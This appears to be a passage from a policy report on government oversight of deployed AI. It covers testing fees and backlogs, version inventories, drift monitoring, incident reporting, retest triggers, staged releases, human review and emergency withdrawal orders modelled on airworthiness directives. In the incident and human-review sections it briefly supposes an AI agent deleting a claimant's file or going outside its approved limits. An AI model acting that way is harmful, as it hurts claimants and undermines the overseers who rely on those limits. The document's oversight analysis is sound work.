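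Fees could make the budget grow with the workload. If each vendor pays the full cost of testing its system, the fees from eight more systems will cover eight more tests, though hiring and training the testers takes time. The danger is that the tester could come to depend on money from the vendors it tests, much as GAO found that NASA's safety staff depended on money from the work they oversaw. The fees should therefore go into a common fund, like the one that paid the pollution auditors in Gujarat. Small vendors may need a discount, and the legislature should pay for a minimum staff so that the tester can keep operating in years when few systems need testing.

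| Remedy | Effect on a backlog that grows by three systems a month | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Priority by consequence | Shifts the delay to less important systems | Minor systems never get a test |
| Surge laboratories | Stop the growth if they can finish more than three a month | They are not ready when the tester needs them |
| Time limits | None, unless they send systems elsewhere or let them through | Systems go into use untested |
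| Fees | Stop the growth once they have paid for enough new testers | The tester comes to depend on vendors |

Priority and surge laboratories should come first because they can help within weeks. Fees are a better long-term source of money than an annual appeal to a minister who may want fewer tests. If the tester still cannot keep up, the government should delay the less urgent systems and publish the waiting list. Otherwise the tester will probably spend less time on each system, and agencies will have no way to tell a thorough test from a hurried one.

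## Monitoring, retesting and withdrawing systems

An official approves one version of a system, which works with the data and staff the agency has at the time. The system, data and staff will all change. When the evidence behind the approval no longer applies, someone has to notice and either retest the system or withdraw it.

### An inventory of versions

If version 4 of a fraud model has a serious fault, the centre first has to find out which agencies are running it. American agencies report their AI uses to the White House once a year, which is too seldom to show who is running a given version now. A useful inventory would have an entry for every deployment, listing the version, threshold, purpose, latest test results and a contact the centre can reach at night. It should also record what the agency will do if the model has to be turned off.

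Models built into other products are the hardest to list. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, who compares the approach in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy to electricity, because the department will build AI into many systems instead of running separate AI programmes. That is a sensible way to use AI, but an office that buys scheduling software may not know which language model it contains. Contracts should require vendors to name the model and report every version change.

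A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can change it without telling the agency. The agency can check for this by sending the model the same 50 old claims every night. If the model has always given those claims the same scores and then gives different ones, something has changed. A language model's answers to the same input often vary, so the agency would have to look for a shift in the average score instead.

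Congress is considering an AI registry for the Pentagon, which a House subcommittee proposed in May 2026 in its part of the annual defence bill (the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). The registry would record the version history, performance and security of AI on "enterprise" platforms, which serve several parts of the department. It would not have to cover a targeting tool that belongs to a single programme, although a fault in such a tool could do far more harm than one in a shared chatbot.

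The bill was not yet law in early December. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Both chambers released new texts on 8 December, but differences remained (Aviation Week, 2026, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*). Marcia Smith reported that the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded (2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The May proposals on AI may therefore change or be dropped before a final vote.

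### Monitoring by the agencies and the centre

Suppose each of the ten agencies handles 500 honest claims a week, and the model normally flags ten of them, until a faulty update raises this to 15. A single agency would have trouble noticing, since chance alone produces 15 or more in about one week in 12. But the weekly total across all ten agencies rises from 100 to 150, which would almost never happen by chance. Agencies should therefore send their figures to the centre every week, as well as monitoring their own high-impact AI as M-25-21 requires.

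The total can also hide a local fault. If a broken scanner increases one agency's wrong flags from 10 to 30, the total rises only from 100 to 120. The centre might dismiss that as a bad week, but the agency would almost certainly notice that its own count had tripled.

Both counts arrive late, because an agency learns that a flag was wrong only when an investigator finishes the file. If the queue is six weeks long, the faulty update could affect claimants for six weeks before it shows up in the figures. The total number of flags is a quicker signal, since the agency knows it the same day. A sudden rise could reflect a real increase in fraud rather than a fault in the model, but it is a good reason to investigate some of the new flags first. The agency should also investigate a few randomly chosen claims that the model did not flag, to learn what kinds of fraud it misses.

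### Incident reports

Statistics will not pick up rare but serious events, such as an AI agent deleting a claimant's file, so the centre needs reports from the people who saw them happen.

The House Armed Services Committee draft would create an AI incident reporting programme for the Pentagon. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the programme would be the first of its kind, but many details are still vague. Under the draft, an incident occurs when an AI system causes unintended harm, goes outside its approved limits, performs much worse in realistic conditions, or behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused serious harm. Including near misses is wise because they are usually more common than accidents and can reveal the same faults.

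A designated official would receive the reports and decide whether the whole department, one programme or only the local agency needs to respond to each. This should be done centrally because an agency that finds the fraud model flagging people who have moved house may assume that its own address records are to blame, whereas the official can ask the other nine agencies whether they have the same problem.

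After a department-wide incident, the draft requires a written plan of correction, and somebody must confirm that the unit has made any fixes in the plan before the unit continues to use the system. But the draft doesn't require anyone to confirm that the fixes work, and the Secretary can choose whether to order a retest. A better rule would require a retest focused on the fault after every department-wide incident.

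The draft also protects service members, civilian staff and contractors from retaliation for reporting in good faith. Aviation goes further by separating the people who receive reports from the people who punish. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA instead of the FAA. An AI testing authority that also approves systems or awards contracts should consider a similar arrangement, because agencies will hesitate to report their own mistakes to it.

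Even with protection, people will not report everything. Suppose a shared fault causes one incident at each of the ten agencies, and each agency has a 20% chance of reporting it. The centre then has an 89% chance of receiving at least one report but only about a 32% chance of receiving three or more. If it waits for three reports, it will usually miss the fault, so it should call the other agencies after the first serious report.

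Vendors often learn of faults before their customers do. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate Senate proposal that would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days. But the seven days begin when the company finds that the problem is "material", so a company that is slow to decide gets more time. It would be safer to count from when an employee first records the problem.

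### Changes that should trigger a test

Before changing a system, an agency should know which changes will invalidate an earlier test result. The table gives a starting point for the fraud model and its possible successors.

| Change | Example | Test | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 4 replaces version 3 | Short repeat of the central test, followed by a full test if results are worse or the use could do grave harm | Central tester; each agency checks its own software connection |
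| Instructions | An agency rewrites a language model's prompt | The central test cases again, with the new prompt | The agency, or the central tester if several agencies share the prompt |
| Tools | An agent gains the ability to send letters | Deliberate attempts to make it misuse the tool | Central tester for the tool; agency for its own permissions |
| Data | Tax records replace the income that claimants declare | A random sample of local claims, with results for each group of claimants | The agency |
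| User group | Temporary staff replace experienced investigators | Wrong flags planted among real ones | The agency |
| Purpose | A flag that only ordered the queue now suspends payment | A new classification, then full central and local tests | An outside body classifies the use; the central tester and the agency test it |
| Staffing | The agency loses a third of its investigators | Planted flags again, at the new workload | The agency |
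| No known change | A year passes | A random sample of recent claims | The agency |

A change in a system's purpose is the easiest change to overlook because the software stays the same. A manager needs only a single memo to start suspending payments in cases that the model previously just placed in a queue, so the model's technical staff may never hear about it.

Vendors and the agencies waiting for an update both have a reason to call it too minor to test, so the centre should define a minor change in advance. It should also compare each new version with the one that passed the full test, not just with the version before it. If 12 monthly updates each raise the rate of wrong flags by a tenth, the rate climbs from 2% to over 6%, even though each increase looks small.

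The House Armed Services Committee draft includes most of these triggers. It would make the Pentagon update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences the use of force to cover major changes to software, models, data or "operational context". The updated policies would also have to set a timetable for re-evaluating approved systems. But the draft calls for procedures to field systems "rapidly" after a change, and lets the department decide how much testing each change needs.

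### Monthly releases and six-week tests

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy sets a goal of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of release. If a full test takes six weeks, the department will miss that goal by 12 days. One team can complete eight tests a year, so if a new version comes out every month, the team will fall further behind with each release. A second team would stop the backlog from growing, but each test would still take six weeks.

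The strategy puts the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in charge of "eliminating blockers", meaning policies that obstruct the use of AI. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he wanted to see how the military would verify the results, and whether it would need to test a system separately before relying on it for decisions. Testing also delays the use of AI, so the office will have to judge which delays are justified.

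The deadline in the May House draft is less strict. The draft would create a framework "to enable" deployment on shared platforms "within 30 days after public availability", so fast deployment would be possible but not compulsory, and the framework would have to comply with existing testing rules. But the draft requires the department to measure only how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update a model. Officials who have to report their speed to Congress every year, but not the number of faults they let through, will probably concentrate on speed.

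Agencies can have a serious reason to deploy an update before it is fully tested. Suppose version 4 should halve the rate of wrong flags from 2% to 1%, and a full test takes six weeks. The ten agencies together handle 30,000 honest claims in that time, so waiting means 600 wrong flags instead of 300. But if version 4 has a defect that makes it flag 10% of honest claims, using it untested for six weeks means 3,000 wrong flags. Waiting is better only if the chance of such a defect is above about 11%. If the agencies could detect the defect and return to version 3 within a week, a defective version 4 would lead to about 1,000 wrong flags over the six weeks, and waiting would be better only if the chance of a defect was above about 43%.

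This calculation assumes that a wrong flag does limited harm, that staff can undo it, and that version 3 is still available. The calculation does not justify releasing an untested version of a system that selects military targets, because a week of bad recommendations could kill people before anyone noticed. So the right speed depends on how quickly an agency can detect a fault and reverse its effects.

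The table compares several ways a government can shorten the wait, assuming that a full test takes six weeks, a repeat test takes five days and a new version comes out every 30 days.

| Method | When users get a new version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full test of every version, with two teams | Day 42 | Misses a 30-day goal |
| Full test that starts 12 days before release | Day 30 | Needs the vendor's cooperation |
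| Full test of every second version | Day 42, for half the versions | Users sometimes have a version that is 102 days old |
| Short repeat test | Day 5 | Misses small declines and new kinds of fault |
| Staged release after a short test | Day 5 at one agency, later at the others | The first agency's claimants bear the risk |
| Limits on permitted actions | Day 5 for minor tasks, day 42 for the rest | Staff may gradually ignore the limits |

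A short repeat test can reliably detect a large change but will usually miss a small one. Suppose the tester runs version 4 on 1,000 honest claims and rejects it if it flags more than 30. If the version still flags 2% of honest claims overall, it will fail the test about 1% of the time. It will fail about 13% of the time if that rate has risen to 2.5%, and about 94% of the time if it has risen to 4%. The test also can't detect a fault that none of the 1,000 claims triggers, so the tester should replace some of the claims each month.

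Staged release limits the harm from faults that the short test misses. If version 4 flags 4% of honest claims, a fortnight's use produces 200 extra wrong flags across all ten agencies, but only 20 at one. But the first stage has to last long enough for investigators to finish some of the files, or the other nine agencies will adopt the version before anyone knows how it performed at the first. Agencies should take turns going first, so that the same claimants don't always bear the risk.

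An agency can also restrict what a new version can do. For example, the latest language model might summarise claim files from the fifth day but have no access to the payment system until it has passed the full test. The limit should be built into the software, because a written instruction not to use a feature is easy to forget.

Skipping versions is the best choice where errors are irreversible and the current version works well. The agency then needs a contract that keeps each tested version available until its successor has passed, which takes 102 days from release in the example. It should also be able to adopt a skipped version early if that version fixes a dangerous fault.

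Early access would let the tester still run the full test and meet the 30-day goal. A large customer such as the Pentagon could require early access in its contracts. The tester would still have to check that the released version was the one it had tested.

GAO made a related argument about weapons in December 2025. It found that leading companies develop complicated products in short cycles of design, testing and correction, with user feedback throughout. It recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when a programme first plans what to buy, test repeatedly instead of once near the end, and use "digital twins", detailed virtual copies of a system. The department's policies on software and urgent purchases already contained some of this advice, but its policies for the purchasing pathways that account for most weapons spending largely did not. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations,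 partly agreed with five and rejected one.

GAO's advice concerns weapons in general, and only part of it applies to commercial AI. The Pentagon can involve its testers before a missile's design is final, but it buys language models after their developers have finished them. It can still test the models repeatedly and collect comments from users. If the centre keeps its test cases, software and past results for reuse, it needs to do new work only on what has changed in each version, and the full test may eventually take less than six weeks.

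### Human review when there are fewer humans

Agencies often rely on human review to catch what the tests missed. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" at a conference in October 2026, though he was not announcing department policy. Will reports that Rojas would let AI agents do the work and "then report back to us". The agents would have minimal privileges, and the department would monitor its networks continuously. He would allow this only where an agency had analysed its networks and had a strong framework for managing risk.

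At the same conference, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, because whoever hands it over is still responsible for the consequences.

Rojas is right that a rule requiring human review does little good if nobody has time to do it. At the first agency in the earlier example, the model flags 190 honest people in 10,000 claims. If investigators catch 80% of these errors, 38 people are wrongly penalised. If the agency then loses half its investigators and the rest hurry, they might catch only 50%, and 95 people would be wrongly penalised.

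His alternative works well against actions that software can block. An agent without permission to delete records cannot delete them, however badly it reasons, and network monitoring can show if it tries to reach a system it should not be using. But the fraud model has permission to flag claimants, so tight privileges will not prevent it from wrongly flagging an honest one, and network monitoring will show nothing unusual.

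An agency with too few reviewers should use them where a mistake would be hardest to undo. Staff can check a random sample of routine letters after the system has sent them, because a second letter can usually correct an error. They should check every decision to stop a payment before the payment stops. If there aren't enough staff for that, the agency should return the model to ordering the queue and keep making the payments. If the official approved the model because people would review its decisions, the approval should lapse when those people leave.

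### Airworthiness directives

Sometimes no local safeguard is enough, and every unit has to stop at once. Aviation has a well-tested way to arrange this, called an airworthiness directive. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine or part that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive lists the affected products, what owners must do and the deadline. Flying an affected aircraft without complying breaks federal law.

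The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive and invites comments before issuing it. In an emergency it can send the directive straight to known owners and operators and require action before the next flight. An operator may propose a different remedy that is equally safe, but the FAA has to approve it. The FAA therefore sets the required result centrally, while airlines do the work.

A 2025 aviation case closely resembles a faulty model update. On 30 October an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down, injuring several people. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer. On 28 November the European Union's aviation regulator issued an emergency directive that required airlines to fix affected aircraft before their next flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and most could be fixed by reinstalling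 an earlier version of the software. By 1 December fewer than 100 still needed work.

The correction was fast because the airlines knew which computer and software each aircraft had, and an earlier version was ready to install. A government that orders ten agencies to stop using version 4 of the fraud model needs the same two things. If version 3 is no longer available, the agencies may have to examine claims by hand, and people will wait longer for their money.

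Directives fail when the authority misjudges the problem. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018 that added instructions to the flight manual about unwanted nose-down movements, but the aircraft kept flying. An FAA analysis the next month estimated that, without a software fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash came on 10 March 2019, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so. The directive had depended on pilots to recognise and counter the fault within seconds. A central AI authority would make a similar mistake if it responded to a bad update by telling caseworkers to be more careful.

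An AI authority also has more trouble tracking systems than the FAA has tracking aircraft, because aircraft have registration numbers and people can copy software without telling anybody. But a vendor can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, much faster than an airline can repair its fleet. Switching it off that quickly is dangerous if a unit using the model has no fallback.

Few bodies that test AI have powers similar to the FAA's. CAISI and the British AI Security Institute have no such power. The European Commission, through its AI Office, probably comes closest. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. But the request goes to the developer, not to the offices that use the model, and the Act does not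 cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. In the United States, the FDA can order the recall of a dangerous medical device, including one that uses AI, although it relies mainly on manufacturers' own tests.

The May House draft could give the Pentagon something similar by letting the Secretary restrict deployment in response to a serious incident. The department's chain of command makes such an order easier to enforce than among civilian agencies. The draft does not require units to confirm that they have received the order or have a fallback, so the department would have to add those rules.

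The centre should ask every agency to confirm that it has acted on an order. If each of the ten agencies has a 90% chance of receiving an order and acting on it the same day, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. Giving each agency a second, equally reliable and independent contact raises the chance that all ten act to 90%. The centre should telephone any agency that has not replied within a few hours. It should also hold an unannounced drill once or twice a year, in which each agency switches to its fallback for an afternoon.
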